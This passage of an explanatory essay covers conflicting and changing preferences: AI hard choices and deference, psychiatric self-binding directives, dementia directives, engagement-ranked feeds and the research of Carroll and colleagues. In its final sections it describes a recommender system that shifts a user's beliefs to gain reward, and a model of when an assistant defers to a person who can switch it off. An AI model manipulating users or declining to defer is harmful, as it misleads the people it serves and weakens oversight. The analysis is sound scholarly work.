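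Most AI systems that pursue several objectives cannot represent hard choices. Designers often give each objective a weight and have the system choose the option with the highest total, which assumes that every option can be ranked against every other. Other systems list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but this list doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang observes that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both appear on it, since the cake is better in one respect.

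Wang suggests combining several scoring models, each with a different but permissible set of weights, and acting only when they agree. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose joining the fight scores 8 for its contribution to the war and 2 for the mother's welfare, while staying scores 3 and 7. The models give the war a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and the rest to the mother's welfare.

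| Option | War weighted 0.4 | War weighted 0.5 | War weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Join, contribution 8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Join, contribution 8.5 | 4.6 | 5.25 | 5.9 |
| Join, contribution 11 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

A system that used only the middle weight would rate the original options equally, and a slight increase in the student's contribution would make it send him to war. The combined system's models disagree about the original options, still disagree after a slight increase, and agree only after a large one. Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it.

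The method depends on someone deciding which weights are permissible. Suppose a designer included a model of Huck that gave great weight to Miss Watson's claim to own Jim. That model's verdict would differ from the others', and the system would classify betraying Jim as a hard choice. Disagreement among models is therefore a reason for an assistant to hesitate only if each model represents a reasonable way to weigh what matters.

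Once an assistant has identified a hard choice, it can return it to a person, pick at random, or form a preference of its own. Picking at random seems fine when someone can't decide between a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but not when a student may be about to leave his mother. If the student deliberates and comes to prefer fighting, he has changed who he is, which a coin toss could not do for him. This resembles Carlsmith's idea that people create some of their values by choosing. An assistant that formed the preference for him would take away his chance to shape himself in this way. Wang also warns that an AI able to revise its own objectives might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours.

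Returning the choice is therefore usually the best option when there is time. Wang describes a liver transplant study in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and measured deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. They identified the policies that were worse than some alternative on every measure and left the choice among the others to policymakers. A self-driving car can't stop to consult its passengers about every difficult trade-off, so its designers have to settle many of them in advance. Wang gives considerations for and against letting AI systems resolve hard choices themselves but doesn't reach a general verdict.

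*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines when an assistant would leave decisions to a person. In the paper's model, the assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to someone who can approve its plan or switch it off. The paper proves that the assistant always defers to a perfectly rational person. It defers to someone whose rationality is limited only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants.

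Benavoli and colleagues also prove that a person will look less than rational to the assistant if she must give the kind of arbitrary answers Flanigan and Si describe. An assistant that treats these answers as mistakes could become less willing to defer to her on exactly the choices her preferences leave open. They conclude that designers should stop assuming people always have a preference. Most preference data used to train language models come from annotators who must pick one of two answers and cannot say the two are incomparable.

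Deferring suits Sartre's student better than Huck, whose preferences were not incomplete in this way. If an assistant had asked Huck in the canoe what it should do, he would have told it to turn Jim in. If it had left him to answer the men himself, Jim would have been safe, but only because Huck failed to do what he thought was right.

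## Patients who bind their future selves by directive

Some people can predict when their judgement will fail. A self-binding directive is a document in which a person, while well, consents to psychiatric treatment during a later episode of illness and instructs clinicians to provide it even if she then refuses. It suits people with bipolar disorder, who have healthier periods between episodes of mania or depression. Many people call it a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens and to ignore his pleas for release.

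Imagine a woman who has had three manic episodes. In each one she hardly slept, gave away her savings and said she had never felt better. After each one she wished someone had stopped her sooner. Doctors can usually treat her against her will only if there is a risk of significant harm to health. The researcher Matthé Scholten explains in Medical Xpress (2023) that social and financial damage often comes before that point, and that patients regret it afterwards.

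Like Beth, who avoids the donut shop, this woman predicts what she will do later and plans around it. The smokers who broke their deposit contracts lost only money, but her directive authorises other people to take her to hospital and medicate her while she objects. She also cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the difference from an ordinary advance directive. If she refuses treatment during an episode, her refusal contradicts the instructions she gave her clinicians in the directive.

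### The procedure in the Netherlands

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with legislation on these directives. An act published in Staatsblad (2006), the Dutch official gazette, added them to the law on psychiatric admission, and patients have been able to use them since 2008. The Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act replaced that law in 2020 and kept the directives.

Anyone aged 16 or over can make a directive if she is capable of "a reasonable appreciation" of her interests concerning her psychiatric care, which is the Act's test of decision-making capacity. She writes it with the clinician responsible for her treatment, and an independent doctor certifies that she has capacity. Under the articles reproduced on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation website, the directive must state:

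- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- the care she accepts, and for how long at most;
- the circumstances in which it must end;
- how long the directive remains valid;
- which relatives or friends to contact.

She signs it together with her clinician and the provider's medical director, who sends a copy to the public prosecutor.

When the circumstances described in the directive arise, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment before clinicians can begin, according to Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025), a judge deciding on compulsory care asks whether the patient has a mental disorder, whether it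 creates a risk of harm to her or others, and whether the proposed care is a proportionate last resort. The same criteria apply to patients without a directive. The directive therefore seems to affect when and how doctors may treat her more than whether they may treat her.

It may not help much with timing either. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), a comparison of three countries, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks. The woman in the example could give away her savings in an afternoon, so authorisation could come too late to stop her.

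A directive is not required to include a test of capacity at the time of treatment, but the courts appear to have added one. A consultation response on Internetconsultatie.nl quotes a ruling that a judge who authorises compulsory care must assess whether the patient has capacity. If the medical report doesn't cover this, the judge must get a statement from an independent doctor or clinical psychologist. The response notes that a draft bill would instead have the care provider assess capacity when imposing treatment. That would be faster, but the person who wants to treat the patient would also decide whether her refusal counts.

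She can change or withdraw the directive at any time, under the same conditions that applied when she made it. During a manic episode, she would therefore need an independent doctor to certify her capacity, and this requirement keeps the directive binding. Read literally, the rule also requires the clinician and the medical director to sign the withdrawal, even when she is well. It would be hard to defend using that requirement to hold her to a directive she has come to reject while well. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision-Making about Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* (2024) describes wide agreement that a patient with capacity can always revoke her earlier consent.

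These rules still apply in 2026. The draft bill would address the four-week delay by letting clinicians begin temporary treatment under a directive as soon as the prosecutor has applied to the judge. In January, the health ministry planned to send parliament a bill amending the Act in the fourth quarter, according to a list from the government's publications service, Officiële bekendmakingen. A later list from the service, *Bijlage 2*, covers the period to March 2027 and no longer includes the bill.

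Gloeckler and colleagues contrast the Dutch system with those of Germany and Switzerland. In Germany, a directive that refuses psychiatric treatment is binding even after doctors commit the patient to hospital, and she can revoke it without formalities. In Switzerland, once doctors have committed her, they must take a directive into account but need not follow it. The Dutch rules make it hard for a sick patient to withdraw her consent to treatment, while the German rules make it easy for her to withdraw a refusal. Both make it easier for treatment to go ahead when she changes her mind, although German law gives much more protection to a refusal she maintains.

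### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) was the first large study of why patients want or reject these directives. In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The researchers analysed answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77 per cent) thought a "self-binding statement" was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13 per cent) were neutral and 90 (10 per cent) were against.

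The researchers also asked why, and 565 people gave usable answers. Of these, 463 were in favour, 37 ambivalent and 65 opposed. A third of the 565 had been formally detained. The proportion was higher among supporters (36 per cent) than among opponents (25 per cent), which is some evidence against the idea that people support compulsion only until they have experienced it.

Nearly nine in ten supporters explained their support by saying that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13 per cent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One respondent said they often came out of an episode extremely grateful to be alive, but in the next episode the same suicidal thoughts returned and again seemed to be true desires. Another said that allowing staff to detain her "gives back the power to me".

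Half the opponents had practical worries, most commonly that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Two in five thought their thinking during an episode could be valid, and as many objected on grounds such as human rights and respect. One wrote that even when mad she had a right to make decisions, including bad ones. Another enjoyed her mania, which she found happy and productive, and feared that a psychiatrist would press her to agree to hospital treatment for it.

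The survey shows that many patients want this option, but its figures warrant caution. Only 5.6 per cent of the patients and carers on the list completed a questionnaire, and those who did were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question opened with the statement that some people think such a document is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It was also about whether clinicians should respect an advance care plan that the person no longer agreed with, and didn't mention compulsory treatment. A few people took it to cover plans that refuse treatment, and opposed it because a doctor might then have to leave a dangerously ill patient at home.

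Respondents were presumably well enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so the survey mostly records what people think when they are well. It cannot show how many would have disagreed during an episode. But unlike Alice at the start of her walk, many respondents had experienced both states and could compare them.

Their answers also challenge a prominent view of disability rights. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment and assessments of mental capacity, yet it affirms that disabled people have a right to plan ahead. A patient who signs a self-binding directive uses that right to request involuntary treatment.

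### Use and outcomes

An interview study from the Netherlands, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), reports that very few patients complete a directive under the Dutch law and that clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Yet thousands of Dutch psychiatric patients receive compulsory care. Moinat (2026), in a set of parliamentary questions titled *De stijging van verplichte zorg in de ggz*, cites inspectorate figures showing that their number rose from 13,022 in 2024 to 13,722 in 2025.

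Research on outcomes mostly concerns psychiatric advance directives in general, including ones that patients can revoke. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses, in which such directives and similar crisis plans reduced involuntary commitments by 25 and 23 per cent. These results don't show whether self-binding works, and involuntary commitment is a poor measure of it. A directive that brought the woman in the example into hospital a week earlier, against her protests, would count as a failure in these statistics even if she considered it a success. Better measures would be how much she lost during the episode and what she thought of her treatment six months later.

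*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles that give reasons for or against these directives. According to a summary by King's College London, the researchers still saw a need for pilot projects, with safeguards such as independent review and careful assessment of capacity. The case for self-binding therefore depends more on what patients say they want than on evidence that it benefits them.

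### Margo and the authority of earlier wishes

A directive can also cover a condition from which nobody recovers. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described his visits to Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump at random. She painted nearly the same picture repeatedly, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

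In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin added an imaginary detail to Margo's case. Suppose that years earlier, while her mind was clear, she had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure, and she is enjoying her life.

Dworkin thinks that withholding the antibiotics respects Margo's autonomy. Under his principle of precedent autonomy, decisions a person made while competent keep their authority after she loses the capacity to make new ones. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, not because they are always the best judges of their own interests. Margo can still want a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about what her life as a whole should be like,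 so her present wishes do not cancel her earlier decision the way a change of mind would.

Dworkin also thinks it may be in Margo's interests to die. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things such as food or painting, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes her life good, such as raising children well or not ending her days dependent on others. Someone can have a critical interest in something she will never experience, as when she wants her children to do well after her death. Margo's experiential interests favour the antibiotics, but Dworkin gives more weight to her critical interests, which he thinks were settled while she was competent. He admits that we might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, but says that saving her would violate her autonomy.

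Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent whole, and thinks many take life more or less as it comes. People who sign directives about dementia often know little about it, and may imagine only misery. Nobody has to discuss the decision with them the way a doctor would discuss a competent patient's refusal of treatment. Above all, following the directive would clearly harm a contented woman for the sake of interests she no longer cares about. Dresser would let advance refusals govern some cases, but not when the patient evidently still gets something from her life.

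Dresser's point about information applies much less to bipolar disorder. A woman who has been through three episodes knows what they are like, and Dutch law requires her to write the directive with a clinician. Margo could have learned a lot about dementia from other people, but by the time she knew it from experience, she could no longer revise her directive.

Dworkin could answer that people often make binding choices on poor information, and that a better-informed Margo might have signed the same paper. That defends her right to sign, but it doesn't answer the objection that the harm now falls on someone who is happy. His supporting example doesn't answer that objection either. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions and then, while deranged, asks for one. Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate the man's autonomy if he would later recover and be appalled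 to have had it. That seems plausible partly because the man would later be appalled, whereas no later Margo will object to the antibiotics.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's account of what patients like Margo have lost. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, meaning that they think some of their desires are worth having and would regard losing them as a mistake. Valuing something in this sense does not require a view of one's life as a whole. If she is right, such a patient's present wishes have some authority of their own and are not just evidence of what the patient enjoys. It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo values her painting in this sense or merely likes doing it.

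### Whether the later patient is the same person

Dworkin assumes that the Margo who signed and the Margo with pneumonia are one person. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason to doubt that this settles the matter. Parfit thinks that psychological connections matter in survival, rather than identity itself. These connections include memories, intentions that a person later carries out, and beliefs and desires that persist, and they can be strong or weak. If few of them link someone to her later self, Parfit thinks her relation to that self becomes more like her relation to another person, and that she may do wrong by imposing serious harm on it. Margo's directive would then be more like refusing antibiotics for a stranger, which she has no right to do. Dresser had drawn on Parfit in earlier work to question whether a competent person's directive should govern a severely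 demented patient.

In Parfit's own example of self-binding, weak psychological connections protect the earlier self's wish, whereas in Margo's case they undermine it. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates, and he fears that he will become more conservative with age. He signs a deed giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to give it, whatever he later says, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to someone else.

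The cases differ in what the earlier self controls. The nobleman wants to give away land on which his later self has no special claim, while Margo's directive determines what happens to the later patient's own life. That is harder to justify the more separate the earlier and later selves are, and if they were completely separate, the directive would have no authority.

Few people would fully accept that conclusion. If the woman who signed had ceased to exist, Margo's husband would be a widower and her savings would belong to her heirs. Since we don't believe this, we probably think of her as the same person, greatly changed. But on Parfit's argument, that change can reduce the directive's authority even if Margo is still the same person.

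The same reasoning creates a problem for supporters of psychiatric self-binding. One respondent to the survey by Gergel and colleagues justified it by saying that in an episode, "I'm a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Taken literally, that would be an argument against the directive, because one person's consent cannot authorise doctors to treat another. Gergel and colleagues suggest that people who say this may be deliberately exaggerating to distance themselves from their behaviour when ill. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* reports that participants in research on self-binding in three European countries expressed little or no worry about identity between past and present selves. They may not have considered it, but Parfit's theory mostly supports them in the case of bipolar disorder. A woman who recovers from mania usually regains her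 earlier plans and values and remembers much of what happened, so she is strongly connected to the person who signed.

### What separates the two cases

If clinicians follow a manic patient's refusal of treatment, they will probably have to answer within months to a patient who again wants what she wrote in her directive. But her manic wishes also return in the next episode, so recurrence alone is no reason to favour the wishes she has when well. Nor is the length of each state, since someone who was manic for most of the year could still reasonably ask for treatment.

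Later approval also matters, because the woman with bipolar disorder can remember the episode once she recovers and judge how the clinicians treated her. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients looked back on their involuntary treatment as justified. Not all patients did, so a directive is a better guide than a general expectation of gratitude. Approval after treatment also raises the worry about brainwashing that arose for an idealised Huck, since a drug that changes a patient's mind could itself cause her to approve of the treatment. The woman's directive partly answers this worry, because she stated her standard before the treatment began. Margo will never approve or disapprove of either decision, because she will go on painting if she gets the antibiotics and die if she doesn't.

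Capacity gives a patient's choices when well more authority than her choices when manic, provided that clinicians can assess it without relying on the choice in dispute. If a doctor could conclude that she lacks capacity because she refuses treatment, any refusal would be grounds for overriding it. Two rules in English law are meant to prevent this. Clinicians must assess whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, and they may not treat an unwise decision as enough to show incapacity.

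It is difficult to judge whether a patient can weigh information. A manic woman may understand that she is giving away her savings and say that money no longer matters to her. A doctor who calls this a failure to weigh the information, rather than a change in values, is likely to be comparing it with what she cares about when well, and so favouring those values in advance. The directive can help by listing signs that anyone can check, such as three nights without sleep. But these signs show only that an episode has begun, not that she has lost the ability to decide.

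Most respondents who discussed the matter described the loss of judgement as a distinct shift, and few feared that clinicians would act too early. If they are right, clinicians can wait for the shift without losing much time. One ambivalent respondent, however, had sometimes been unwell but still able to make her own decisions. For someone like her, treatment may come after the damage if clinicians wait until she loses capacity, but acting earlier means overriding a competent refusal.

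Margo's lack of capacity is much easier to establish, because a doctor can see, without asking whether she wants to live, that she does not follow the book she is reading. If incapacity were enough to make an earlier wish binding, hers would be the clearer case for following the directive, yet most people find it more troubling. Incapacity can explain why a patient's refusal isn't decisive, but clinicians still need a reason to impose something she doesn't want. They have one with the manic patient, because she will probably recover and live with the consequences. In Margo's case, the only person who will live with the consequences is the one now enjoying her life, so Dresser seems right that her present interests should prevail.

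The respondent who enjoyed her mania shows how much this reasoning depends on the individual patient. She valued those episodes when she was well, and said that her most destructive behaviour came during severe depression. A directive covering only depression would fit everything she said. Extending it to mania would reflect the psychiatrist's view of her illness rather than her own, since she wanted to avoid hospital for mania both during the episodes and between them.

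## Users who scroll longer than they want to

Social media companies decide what to show users largely by predicting what those users will do. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way treats engagement as a sign that the user wants more of the same, which is the reasoning that would have led an observer to conclude that Alice wanted more donuts.

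Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this would be a mistake even for a company that cared only about its users' happiness. They imagine a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want the bowl refilled, or may hope someone takes it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

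### How a longer session can leave the user worse off

Their model divides the user into an impulsive process, system 1, and a reflective process, system 2. The user sees a series of items, such as short videos. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine how the session goes:

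- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested;
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes;
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more;
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user gains *v̄* − *W* from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. She then continues for as long as each item happens to catch her impulsive side, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Her expected session length and her expected welfare, as system 2 judges it, are therefore:

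length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It predicts what system 1 will do there, as Beth predicts what she will do at the donut shop, and stays away if the expected welfare is negative.

Engagement and welfare can diverge, as an example with illustrative numbers (not from the paper) shows. Let *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8, so the user really wants five videos on average. In the first case, each video is worth 2 to her however moreish it is. In the second, moreish videos are also more enjoyable, and each video is worth 2 + 0.8*p*.

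| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Welfare if value is fixed | Welfare if value rises with *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the company changes its selection of videos and the average session grows from five videos to six. If the videos have only become more moreish, her welfare has fallen from 5 to 4, but if they have also become more enjoyable, it has risen from 5 to 6. Session lengths are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them whether she is better off. A charity that built a browser plug-in to re-rank her feed for her own good would have the same problem if it relied on the same data.

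As videos become more moreish, a user's engagement rises until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves her with zero welfare. In the example, this happens at *p* = 5/6, where she watches ten videos and is no better off than if she hadn't opened the app. If the videos become any more moreish, she goes "cold turkey". A company that took her long sessions as a sign of satisfaction would not expect her to quit.

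The reflective process decides whether the user opens the app, so her visits should be better evidence of her welfare than the length of her sessions. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system built on this idea. It estimates what people value on reflection from when they return. But people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out.

Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences and system 1 is an obstacle to them. Session data cannot confirm this. Researchers could get better evidence by giving people a way to restrain themselves and seeing whether they use it.

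### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran such an experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and asked them to install an app that recorded their Android phone use. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They tested two treatments, randomly assigning participants to each independently of the other.

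One treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78 per cent of people with this option set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the study. Access to the limits reduced use of these apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access.

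These limits are a commitment device, like the deposit accounts for smokers in Mindanao. The limits were far more popular, but they were free, whereas the smokers had to risk their savings. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that only offering the feature would have had less effect.

The other treatment tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. During those weeks, the people offered payment used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the control group, or 39 per cent less. They still used them 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, apparently because cutting down had made the apps less attractive.

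Participants predicted this lasting effect well but barely acted on it. Those who were going to be paid knew three weeks in advance, so anyone who considered her own habits had a reason to start cutting down early. The reduction before the payments began was only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero. People also underestimated their future use, by about 6 minutes a day in the control group, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. In the terms used for Alice and Beth, most seem largely sophisticated and slightly naive.

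Allcott and colleagues use these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, so the estimate assumes that the earlier choice is the one that counts, as the long-run criterion does for Alice. Participants wanted the limits and used them, which gives the assumption some support here. The figure also depends on other assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of a pandemic, and reweighting them to resemble the American population increases the estimate. Gentzkow disclosed that he had done litigation consulting for clients including Facebook.

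In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent had not wanted to change their phone use at all.

The evidence that people scroll more than they plan to is stronger than the evidence that it makes them unhappy. Paying people to cut down raised an index of their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. The gain came mostly from better concentration, with no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The brief compares this with studies in which people deactivated their accounts. In a 2020 study, four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by the same amount, and in a 2025 study, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about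 0.05. People can also overuse an app and still value it. The brief estimates that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, which is less than its estimate of the value a single platform provides, $50 billion to over $300 billion.

The experiment predates much of the growth of short-form video, which may be harder to stop using than anything the participants had. Courts and legislators have acted without newer measurements of this kind. Allcott and colleagues report that *K.G.M. v. Meta* ended in March 2026 with a finding that Meta and Google were liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't address intent, but it suggests that some overuse would remain even without bad intent.

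### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

A company that doubted that users' behaviour shows what they want could ask them what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested how much difference this would make on Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

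The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. People's choice of accounts to follow does not explain the difference between the feeds, because the chronological feed reflects that choice too.

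Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. For political tweets, therefore, what users do conflicts with what they say they want. For other tweets, engagement seems to be a passable guide to what they want.

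The researchers then built a third feed by ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether they had said they wanted them, and keeping the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, and they made people happier. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the algorithm's selection, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those the algorithm produced.

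This is a cost, though the reader might not complain about it. She may prefer to hear from people who agree with her, on reflection as much as on impulse. The result is a reason not to assume that the preferences people state in a survey are automatically the better ones, and Huck's considered judgement about Jim was a far worse example. The result also shows that a feed can suit each of its users and still harm their relations with each other.

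The researchers removed much of the problem with a small change to how they broke ties. When a reader had rated several tweets equally, they favoured those that were not hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. The resulting feed was much less hostile than either of the original feeds and did not increase the reader's exposure to her own side. It still put the tweets she wanted first, but the researchers had added a value they had not asked her about.

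The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past. The analysis of the third feed was exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the tweets available for it. A platform with millions of posts to choose from could perhaps find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. The audit also covers a single moment, so we can't tell from it how years of using either feed would change people's preferences.

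### When the system changes what its users want

In the phone experiment, three weeks of lighter use changed how much people wanted the apps afterwards, which is a reason to care about those longer effects. A company that chooses someone's videos for years may influence much more than her desire to watch them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences depend partly on the system serving her.

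Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard way of describing a task in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function *R*. The system looks for the policy with the most total reward. To this they add a set Θ of the person's possible "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's actions can move her from one θ to another.

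The standard model assigns one reward to each event. In this model, an event can have a different reward when evaluated from each state the person is in or could be in, so an instruction to maximise reward is incomplete unless it specifies which state's evaluation to use.

Their example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100. In either state, he applies his current ratings to every step, including steps at which he would be in the other state. Over five steps, two simple policies score as follows.

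| Whose evaluation counts | Always show conspiracies | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 300 | 50 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 50 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 50 |

When each step is rated by Bob's preferences at that step, the system accepts one rating of −100 to get four of +100. It changes Bob because doing so earns the most reward, not because it aims to spread conspiracy theories. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come closest to this rule, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

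Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | It can reward turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown, or lead her into a life she will hate |
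| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the system | The system cannot help her improve on that development, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable |
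| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach | It allows only what all of them consider at least as good as inaction, which may be nothing |

The flaw in initial reward is that a system serving Bob's original preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he becomes a poet and finds that he hates the life. The assistant still serves his original ambition, so it keeps him writing even though he wishes every day that it would stop.

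Shortening the system's planning horizon is another possible fix, but it removes some bad incentives and creates others. A system that ignores the future has no reason to invest in changing anyone. This would protect Bob, because showing him conspiracies is worthwhile only over three steps or more. It would not stop clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and only later makes users distrust the recommendations. A system that plans further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

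Their own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy must leave every possible version of the person at least as well off, by that version's own preferences, as if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any version without making another worse off. This protects Bob, since his natural self objects to the conspiracies. But it resembles the rule that left the teacher on her couch because part of her wanted to rest, and it would block a lot of help that people want.

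Adding up the ratings of different selves requires a common scale, and nobody has shown how to find one. A defender of the real-time objective could say that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible for Bob, his natural self should rate it lower than −100. But his influenced self could then raise its own ratings in reply, and nothing in the model would stop the two selves from continuing to change their ratings.

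In a variation on Bob's case, Diana is tired and doomscrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and wants it to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. The states, actions and rewards are the same as in Bob's case except for their names, but many people who want the feed to leave Bob alone will want the trainer to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can give both answers.

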